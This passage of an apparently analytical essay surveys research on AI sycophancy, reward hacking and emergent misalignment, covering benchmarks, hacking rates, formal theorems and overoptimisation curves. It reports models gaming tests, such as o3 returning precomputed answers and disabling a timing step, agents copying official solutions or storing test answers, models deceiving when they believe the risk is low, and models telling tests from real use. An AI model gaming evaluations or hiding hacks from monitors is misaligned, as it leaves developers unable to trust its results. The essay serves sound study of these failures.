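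The rankings differ in at least one case. SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures something broader, the excessive protection of a user's self-image, and ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks capture different behaviours. That is plausible, but one benchmark could also be poor, or the two may have tested different versions of Gemini.

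Flattery and agreement don't always rise together. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports scores for 175 replies at seven levels of sycophancy. On a scale from 0 to 4, overt flattery rose by about 0.83 per level. Conformity with the user's beliefs rose from 0.32 at the lowest level to 1.68 at the fifth, then fell to 0.96 at the top two. A single sycophancy score for these replies would mostly measure flattery.

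The most direct evidence comes from inside the models. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours in simple sums and factual questions: echoing a user's false claim, echoing a true one, and praising the user. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody stated a view. Each layer of a network turns the text into a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, they averaged these lists over examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples without it:

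*w* = average with the behaviour − average without it.

The result is a direction in the space of the network's internal states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99, so the network did not yet distinguish them. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both in every layer.

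Different directions could still have the same effect, so the researchers added a multiple of *w* to the network's internal state while it was producing an answer. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model agree with more false claims but had little effect on praise, and adding the direction for praise did the reverse. They found the same pattern in other models. This is good evidence that a developer could reduce false agreement without changing flattery.

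The study is weaker evidence about what sycophantic agreement is. In its examples, sycophantic and genuine agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so the network may be separating false statements from true ones rather than flattery from sincerity. The researchers also wrote the praise into the replies, using phrases that have little in common with arithmetic answers.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide agreement further into three modes: agreeing for harmony, for approval and to avoid conflict. They instructed the model Gemma 2 to play each mode as a role in 948 situations. An AI judge that saw only the replies identified the role 57.8 percent of the time, while the model's internal states separated the roles perfectly. The perfect separation is less surprising given that the model's input contained a different instruction for each role.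 When they dropped the roles and relied on different kinds of social pressure, they could still tell the modes apart 96.7 percent of the time, but the situations then differed between modes. They also found a strong direction in the internal states that all three modes share, which fits the idea of one phenomenon at least as well as three.

Many of these studies produce sycophancy by instructing a model to be sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for example, studies how people judge chatbots instructed to be objective or sycophantic. A model told to flatter may not behave like one that flatters without being told. The method also affects the best evidence that sycophancy is a single thing. Rehani and colleagues found that one general factor accounted for 61 to 70 percent of the variation in total scores on their scale. But their sycophantic chatbots were told both to agree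 and to flatter, so the two were bound to appear together.

Better evidence that sycophancy is a single trait comes from training. Anthropic reports that after it changed the training data on personal guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. However, the company's classifier combined praise, frankness and willingness to push back in one judgement, so the result can't show whether each improved.

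Sycophancy is probably several behaviours with a partly shared cause. In a survey by Ye and colleagues, about 89 percent of experts attributed it to RLHF or similar training on human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as one form of reward hacking. Training on approval could strengthen both false agreement and flattery, even if a network produces them by different mechanisms.

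To test directly whether agreement, praise and acceptance of doubtful premises have a common cause, researchers could train copies of one model, each with more weight on users' approval than the last, and measure the three behaviors separately. A common cause would make all three rise. If only praise rose, and false agreement responded to some other part of the training, researchers would have good reason to look for separate theories.

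### Whether engineers need more than this

A developer may not need to know how many phenomena a sycophancy test measures. It can put the same questions to the old and new versions of a model and hold back the new one if it gives in to users more often. The scoring rule may be flawed, but its flaws affect both versions equally. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and such a test might well have caught the problem in the April update.

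Some measures already agree fairly well with human judgement. To score excessive praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues estimate how much praise a reply contains and how much the situation warrants:

excess = the larger of 0 and (praise given − praise warranted).

The amount of praise warranted depends on how good the user's contribution is compared with what one would expect of that user. A child who adds 5 and 5 deserves more praise than a mathematics professor who does the same. Given two replies, only one of which human raters found excessive, the measure scored the excessive one higher about 92 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. Its accuracy was 84 percent against the judgements of two schoolteachers who had no part in designing it.

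The engineering case is convincing for a named behaviour such as this one, but not when developers treat the result as a measure of sycophancy in general. Developers tend to test what is easy to count, as Mendel did with his peas. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 cover open agreement with errors that a tester can check, and only one covers subtle deference to a user's supposed abilities. OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test that uses requests for advice.

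A narrow test can also reward a model for overcorrecting. If every user in the test is mistaken, a model that contradicts everyone gets a perfect score. Testers can prevent this by including users who are right, but other kinds of overcorrection are harder to spot. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. The company also found that the model's internal states largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour, but if a model behaved better when it detected a test, its scores would overstate how well it behaves in real use.

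Behavioural tests work best when they isolate the effect of a single sentence, such as one stating the user's opinion. A tester can run the same model on the same question many times, with and without that sentence, and measure how much it changes the answers. This doesn't show why the answers change, and two models with equal scores may agree with users for different reasons and need different remedies.

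A test also cannot show that a model is free of sycophancy. Suppose a chatbot gives no sycophantic replies in 300 independent trials. If its true rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is below 0.1 percent. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each of them asked one such question a week, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 500,000 sycophantic replies a week.

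Even the 1 percent limit applies only to questions like those in the test, and nobody has a theory for determining which other questions are similar in the relevant way. Developers can avoid this problem by measuring real conversations, as Anthropic did, but only after people have received the advice.

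## Reward hacking, from lists of examples to definitions and curves

Reward hacking is easier to define precisely than sycophancy because it involves only the proxy reward that training raises and the true reward that the designers care about. Researchers began by collecting examples. In 2022 they published a formal definition and a formula for how the true reward rises and then falls as a developer optimizes the proxy further.

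### From a boat race to measured rates

In the best-known early example, reported by OpenAI in 2016, an agent steering a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed such failures in the same year under the name "reward hacking". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions older cases. In 2002, for example, engineers evolving a circuit found that it picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Similarly, some universities rejected their best applicants to look more selective.

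In 2018 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published a list of cases of reward hacking. In one, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. A list like this is good evidence that reward hacking occurs in very different systems, but it can't show how often, because people record striking failures but not ordinary successes.

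In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reports how often OpenAI's o3 model hacked its tasks. It did so in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

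Unlike the boat's controller, which had no concept of a race, models like o3 do seem to know when they are doing something wrong. In one run, o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already computed, and disabled a step that the timing depended on. METR asked it ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. People attempting the same tasks were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in this way.

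Rates rose further in 2026 and then fell sharply. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks. For one of these benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, the table gives the share of passed tasks in which they confirmed a deliberate hack. The agent had often looked up the official solution in the stored history of the software it was supposed to fix.

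| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 73% (Claude Fable 5) | 11% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Counting only passed tasks accounts for little of the fall. It could exaggerate the fall, since a model that stops cheating may fail the task, which then isn't counted. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate still fell from 67 to 11 percent.

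Other recent tests also show low rates for the newest models from these two companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety firm Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that the two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat. The improvement is probably real, but METR warned in 2025 that developers should look more carefully if blatant hacking disappeared. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking may teach it to hack in ways the monitor misses.

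### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a developer can safely train a model on a proxy. They call a rule for choosing actions a policy. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the average proxy reward and lowers the average true reward:

proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π).

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 but the true reward falls from 2 to 1, so this proxy is hackable.

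A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot always cleans the same rooms, but not if it may act at random. In the first case, the robot can raise the proxy only by cleaning more of the two rooms that count, and it can give up at most the kitchen in exchange, so its true reward never falls. In the second case, suppose the robot starts by cleaning only the kitchen, which gives a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it instead cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing, its average proxy reward rises to 0.33 while its average true reward falls to 0.5.

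The main theorem generalises this and implies that nearly every proxy is hackable in practice. If a model may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

In its simplest version, the proof uses the same trick as the cleaning example. If the proxy and the true reward have different best or worst policies, switching between those policies gives a hack. Otherwise, rescale both rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose some policy scores 0.2 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. A model that follows the best policy with probability 0.3, and the worst one otherwise, scores 0.3 on both. Switching from the original policy to this mixture raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Such a mixture exists whenever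 a policy's two scores differ, so an unhackable proxy must give every policy the same rescaled score as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem holds even among policies with close to the highest possible proxy reward.

The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will ever produce it. Skalse and colleagues state that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also note that their definition counts some harmless cases as hackable. A policy that solved climate change would presumably score badly on a proxy for washing dishes, which makes the proxy hackable, but a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find that policy in training.

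The theorem applies to almost every proxy, so it doesn't help distinguish good ones from bad ones. HCAST and RE-Bench are presumably both hackable, but the theorem doesn't explain why o3 hacked one of them 43 times as often as the other. A theory that explained this would need assumptions about how the model searches and what it can do, as in the equilibrium model in Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026).

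### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a developer optimizes a proxy more strongly. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model's scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels to predict its preferences.

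One way to use a proxy is best-of-*n* selection. A language model writes *n* answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far this moves the model from where it started, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For best-of-*n* it is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

They wrote *d* for its square root. Picking the best of 1,000 answers, for example, gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a *d* of 2.4. Setting the true reward of the starting model at 0, they found that

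true reward = *d*(α − β*d*).

The constant α determines how quickly the reward rises at first, and β how soon the proxy's errors take over. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

| *d* | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0 | −2.4 |

The slope of the curve is α − 2β*d*, so the true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 5, where it is 2.5. At *d* = 10 the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than if nobody had used the proxy. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline.

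These constants make the arithmetic easy, but reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. With a worse proxy, for which β = 0.25, the peak would come at *d* = 2, which takes about 150 answers per question.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers. It then predicted the results well for up to 60,000 answers, or *d* = 3.2. This was a proper test because they had not used those results to choose the formula, just as Balmer's formula was tested on hydrogen lines he had not used to find it. They also found that β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, which let them predict the height of the peak for proxies of different sizes. The true reward peaked at nearly the same *d* when they used a language model five times as large.

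Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, needed a slightly different formula:

true reward = *d*(α − β ln *d*).

It also moved the model much farther for the same gain, so the same *d* does not mean the same pressure under the two methods. The formula can't be exactly right, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at *d* = 0.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested this second formula on methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the true reward. The formula fitted surprisingly well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

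### How good a law it is

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy, the amount of data it learned from and the method of optimisation, so researchers have to fit them again for each new setting. In this they resemble the constant *A* in the resistivity of cuprates, which changes with the chemical composition, more than the constant in Balmer's formula, which in Rydberg's version applies to every element. The form of the curve does carry over, though researchers have tested this in only a few settings.

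Researchers can explain parts of the curve. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise. Picking the highest score then partly selects for lucky noise, and the expected gain in true quality is only a fraction of the gain in the score:

true gain = proxy gain × (variance of quality)/(variance of quality + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. But noise of this kind can never make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall occurs because strong selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length long after it has stopped helping. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show why the loss should grow as *d*² under best-of-*n* selection.

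Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the rising part. They treat the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of *n* such draws is, on average, about σ√(2 ln *n*) above the mean when *n* is large. The KL divergence is then roughly ln *n*, so the gain is about σ√2 × *d*, which is a straight line in *d*. They also proved a limit that depends on how many comparisons, *M*, the proxy learned from:

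gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of *d*² and ln(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. More pressure therefore stops helping once *d*² reaches the logarithm of the amount of data. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on data.

To test the limit, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln *M*), as they had predicted, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, √(ln *M*) rises by only 40 percent, from 2.53 to 3.55. For the smallest proxies, though, ln *M* fitted about as well as its square root, so the results support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact form.

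Their theory does not predict the fall. The proof that the gain is achievable uses the best possible estimate from the comparisons as its proxy, and following such an estimate never does harm on average. Real proxies are worse estimates. Ten years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the beginning of the curve has been derived, but the fall, which is the dangerous part, is still only an empirical law.

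The curve may also not apply to the cases that matter most. Both main studies used a reward model in place of people, so the results leave out the ways people's ratings differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the law might not hold for models that can. Agents like o3 now look for flaws in their scoring programs, and a smooth curve for average answer quality gives no obvious way to predict how often they will.

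For coding agents, the nearest thing to a law is much rougher. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of each feature, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. It called the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program length. But the fit accounted for only 21 percent of the variation, too little to forecast the gap on a particular task.

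### What counts as a hack

Even the formal definitions disagree. Suppose training moves a model from *d* = 5 to *d* = 7 on the example curve. The proxy reward rises and the true reward falls from 2.5 to 2.1, which is the kind of change Skalse and colleagues had in mind. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. They define hacking as occurring when maximising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. If the starting model is the base policy and training can go no farther than *d* = 7, the true reward ends 2.1 higher than it started, so the change would not be hacking under this definition.

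The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is closer to what a developer worries about, because it doesn't count harmful changes that training never makes. But it also doesn't count what a developer loses by training past the peak.

Experimenters differ even more in how they use the term. Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for behavior during training, when the model can gain reward. METR also uses it for cheating on evaluations, but notes that the model receives no reward there and has presumably carried the behavior over from training. Wang and colleagues apply it even to long-winded answers, and list "specification gaming" and "reward tampering" as related terms.

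Experimenters also disagree about whether a hack must be deliberate. Luo and colleagues require evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific exploit and affected or tried to affect its grade. Zhao and colleagues don't require intent. One of their agents built a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the answers to the visible tests, which nearly anyone would call a hack. But an agent that honestly tries to make two features work together and fails also adds to the gap.

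This difference probably explains why the two studies seem to conflict. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in weaker models, while Luo and colleagues found more hacking in newer, stronger models until the latest releases. Both results can be right, because weak models write code that breaks more easily and strong models are better at finding shortcuts.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) counts guessing an answer or a formula as hacking, though most people would not call it cheating when a student guesses in an exam. It finds hacking in 33.2 percent of attempts at hard science problems, compared with 2.2 percent at easy ones.

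Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. METR saw agents try to read an answer file that did not exist, and counted this as reward hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a model told not to read certain files reasoned that it might still be allowed to run them. Two members of Luo's team independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, hacks and other undeserved passes. They agreed on 31, and one was consistently harsher.

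### Comparing rates

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the measured rate of reward hacking depends on the test. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* gave agents coding tasks in which one test contradicted the rest of the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looked for answers that agents had reached without doing the work, mostly by making up a value that happened to be correct. It reports results for "GPT-Sol", presumably the same model.

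| Study | What counted as a hack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) | Rewriting the program to pass the faulty test | 86% |
| Luo and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | Deliberate exploit on a passed task | 68% |
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | Answer reached without doing the work | about 50% |
| Luo and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | Deliberate exploit on a passed task | 13% |
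| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | Reading the hidden tests or solution | 6% to 34%, depending on the set-up |

The definition can't be the only reason for these differences, because Luo and colleagues used the same one on two benchmarks and got rates of 68 and 13 percent. An agent can hack only if the task makes it possible. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found hacking in most runs on one benchmark and in none on another, a set of mathematics problems. A hacking rate therefore depends on both the model and the test, much as a reading from an early thermometer depended on both the temperature and the liquid.

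The measured rate of hacking also depends on how researchers count. Luo and colleagues mark a task as hacked if any of the model's successful attempts at it was a hack. A model that hacks in 10 percent of its attempts would hack at least one of three attempts 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). Missing results can affect the rate as much. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, many of Gemini's runs ended without a verdict, so its true rate could be anywhere from 25.8 to 54.6 percent.

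What models say they would do can differ greatly from what they do, so asking them can't replace observing them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas but took it in 103 of 120 actual tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 took it in none of 120. Because both models faced the same tasks, the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone. Even so, passing a faulty test that the user supplied could be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. The case for calling it cheating is stronger when the model doesn't mention the conflict, and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained it in only 19 of the 103 cases.

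The most useful studies change one thing and measure the effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through problems. It used eight settings, including one in which a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. The rate of hacking rose by 32 to 170 percent. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough in a task to hack it.

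The same model can also behave differently depending on what it has just seen. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that had no work to look at yet, 33 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied it.

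## Formal models and forecasts of misbehaviour

Developers had already trained their models by the time METR and other testers measured how often the models hacked their tasks. With a theory of misbehaviour, testers should be able to predict some of the results beforehand, as Mendel did for new crosses. A catalogue of past failures allows such predictions only on the assumption that those failures will recur. But a correct prediction doesn't prove that the theory behind it explains anything, since Balmer's formula predicted new spectral lines without explaining them.

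In 2026, researchers published two formal models borrowed from economics, both meant to explain misbehaviour, and a method for forecasting it from training data.

### Reward hacking as a problem of incentives

Wang and Huang adapt a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employer can measure only part of an employee's job. A teacher whose pay depends on test results, for example, has a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

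In the AI version, an agent's work has several qualities, such as accuracy and politeness, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the qualities. More effort always improves a quality, but with diminishing returns. The designers give each quality a weight *w*, and the evaluation rewards each measured quality with a weight *r*. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

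λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)*w* for an unmeasured one.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' aims, drives the agent.

Suppose there are two qualities and the evaluation measures only the first. Let every *w* and *r* be 1, let λ be ½, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent's weights are then 1 and ½. It does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, with 80 percent going to the measured quality and 20 percent to the other. The designers value the resulting work at √0.8 + √0.2 ≈ 1.34. They would have preferred an equal split, which they value at √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41.

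Wang and Huang prove that an agent of this kind always puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than its designers would choose, whatever the training method. This main theorem mostly restates reward hacking in symbols, because the agent by definition gives unmeasured qualities too little weight. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without an evaluation, which would measure how much the agent games the evaluation but not explain why.

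They also define a "distortion index", the agent's weight for a quality divided by the designers' weight. Developers could calculate it before releasing a model by working out how strongly the reward model rewards each quality. If raters reward pleasing answers more than the designers would, for instance, the index should predict sycophancy. Wang and Huang claim that an agent overdoes a measured quality exactly when *r* is greater than *w*. The example above contradicts this, because *r* and *w* are equal there and the agent still spends 80 percent of its effort on the measured quality instead of 50. Even with *r* = 0.8 it would spend 76 percent. Whether an agent overdoes a quality depends on how that quality's index compares with the others, not on whether the index is above 1.

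Their other prediction is about agents that use tools, such as web search or a code editor. Tools interact, so an agent with *T* tools has at least *T* + α*T*(*T* − 1)/2 qualities to get right, where α is the share of pairs that interact. Unless developers' spending on evaluation grows as fast as *T*², the share of qualities they measure falls toward zero. The model doesn't support Wang and Huang's conclusion that hacking must then get worse without limit. The table continues the example, with α = 0.2 and one measured quality per tool.

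| Tools | Qualities | Share measured | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% |

The loss shrinks because the evaluation distorts effort only by drawing it toward measured qualities, which become a tiny part of the whole. The opposite result would require a further assumption, such as rewards that grow as the measured share falls.

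The prediction is still worth testing, for example by giving one AI model more and more tools and checking whether its work gets worse in ways the evaluation doesn't measure. Wang and Huang report no data and leave such experiments to future work. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a version of the index, but that version measures only how well a set of test cases covers each quality, not how much the designers value it. To use Wang and Huang's model to explain why o3 hacked RE-Bench so much more often than HCAST, someone would first have to list the qualities that each benchmark leaves unmeasured and estimate all the weights.

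### Sycophancy as a mistaken belief

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that an agent can act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the world, and that its own actions can keep it from discovering the mistake.

In their model of sycophancy, a user has said something false, and the agent either agrees or honestly corrects the user. Agreement wins approval with probability *p*_S and honesty with probability *p*_H. The agent doesn't know these numbers, and it has only one number of its own, θ, with which to represent them. It takes the chance of approval to be θ if it agrees and 1 − θ if it is honest. It therefore cannot represent a rater who likes both kinds of answer, or neither. If the agent agrees in a share *s* of its replies, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

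θ = *s* × *p*_S + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*_H).

It then agrees if θ is above ½ and corrects the user if θ is below ½.

Suppose that agreement wins approval 60 percent of the time and honesty 80 percent, so honesty is the better strategy. An agent that always agrees arrives at θ = 0.6, infers that honesty would win approval only 40 percent of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest arrives at θ = 0.2 and stays honest. The dividing line is *s* = 0.75, and an agent that begins by agreeing more often than that gets stuck agreeing.

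If the two chances are instead 20 and 40 percent, an agent that always agrees gets θ = 0.2 and switches to honesty. Honesty gives it θ = 0.6, so it switches back, and it never settles. There are four main cases:

| Agreement wins approval | Honesty wins approval | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Less than half | Sycophantic |
| Less than half the time | More than half | Honest |
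| More than half the time | More than half | Either, depending on how it starts |
| Less than half the time | Less than half | Switches back and forth |

An agent that knew both probabilities would choose whichever answer wins approval more often. For the agent in the model, developers must reward honesty more than sycophancy and also keep the probability that sycophancy wins approval below one half.

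This has the form of an explanation because it identifies a cause that someone could in principle remove, and the lock-in and the switching follow from that cause without being assumed. But the threshold of one half exists only because the agent assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1. In ordinary RLHF, when raters choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user, exactly one wins, so the probabilities do add up to 1. The agent's assumption is then correct, and the theory predicts only that chatbots become sycophantic when raters prefer sycophancy.

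Xu and colleagues tested the four cases on models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. A model answered a query containing a factual error, was told whether its answer had been approved, and repeated this 50 times while able to see its last ten results. They tried 100 combinations of the two probabilities. The models were almost always honest where the theory predicts honesty, and they switched answers most often where both answers usually failed. Where both usually succeeded, the results varied widely between runs.

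These results fit the theory, but they also fit a much simpler rule, which is to repeat an answer that won approval and change one that didn't. An agent could follow this rule without any model of the world. It would switch after 80 percent of its answers if both kinds won approval 20 percent of the time, and after 20 percent if both won approval 80 percent of the time. The experimenters also used results in the prompt as a stand-in for training and never changed the models' weights, so the experiment doesn't show that RLHF produces sycophancy in this way.

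In a second experiment, models received 10 points for honesty, 100 for a successful deception and −100 for a deception that was caught. Deception has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45 percent. Xu and colleagues used the system prompt to make some models believe that the risk was at most 10 percent and others that it was at least 90 percent. The first group went on deceiving almost every time even as the true risk approached 100 percent, and the second almost never deceived even when the true risk was zero. Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends more on an agent's prior beliefs than on real penalties, but the experiment mainly shows that models act on beliefs supplied in their instructions.

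The central assumption, that a chatbot cannot separate agreement from honesty, also needs to be tested in models trained with RLHF. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that Qwen3 30B's later layers do distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement. The network might still fail to use that distinction when it learns what wins approval, but nobody seems to have checked.

### How emergent misalignment was found and measured

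In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after they fine-tuned it only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and spoke in favour of eradicating humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery as accidental, and no theory had led Betley's team to look for it.

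Researchers had measurements from inside the models within four months. In June 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues used averages of a network's internal states to extract a direction associated with misaligned answers, much as others later did for sycophancy. The directions from models trained on different harmful data were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. In the same month Miles Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal states into many separate features, and found features of a "misaligned persona" that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour. These researchers already had the tools to look inside the models when the phenomenon appeared, unlike crystallographers before X-rays.

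If removing a direction inside a network changes the model's behaviour, researchers know where to intervene. But this doesn't explain why training on insecure code, which contains nothing about violence, should move a model in that direction. Saying that the model has acquired an evil persona is close to saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property, unless researchers can also use the persona to predict when the misbehaviour will and won't appear.

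Li and colleagues found that the direction is less general than it had seemed. In one model, Olmo, the directions produced by training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the medical-advice and insecure-code directions had a similarity of about −0.04. The version trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. The original similarity may have arisen largely because the training sets shared a format in which a user asks for advice. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average.

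### An empirical law for emergent misalignment

Li and colleagues also predicted which questions would bring out the misbehaviour before they trained the models. They ran each original model on the training examples and averaged its internal states. They then measured how far its internal state on each of 822 new questions lay from that average:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

GPT-5.4 scored the trained models' answers for evilness from 0 to 100. The scores were highest on the questions closest to the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between distance from the training data and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always falls as distance grows. The same models before training showed almost no such pattern (−0.07). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a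 model's internal states before training could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

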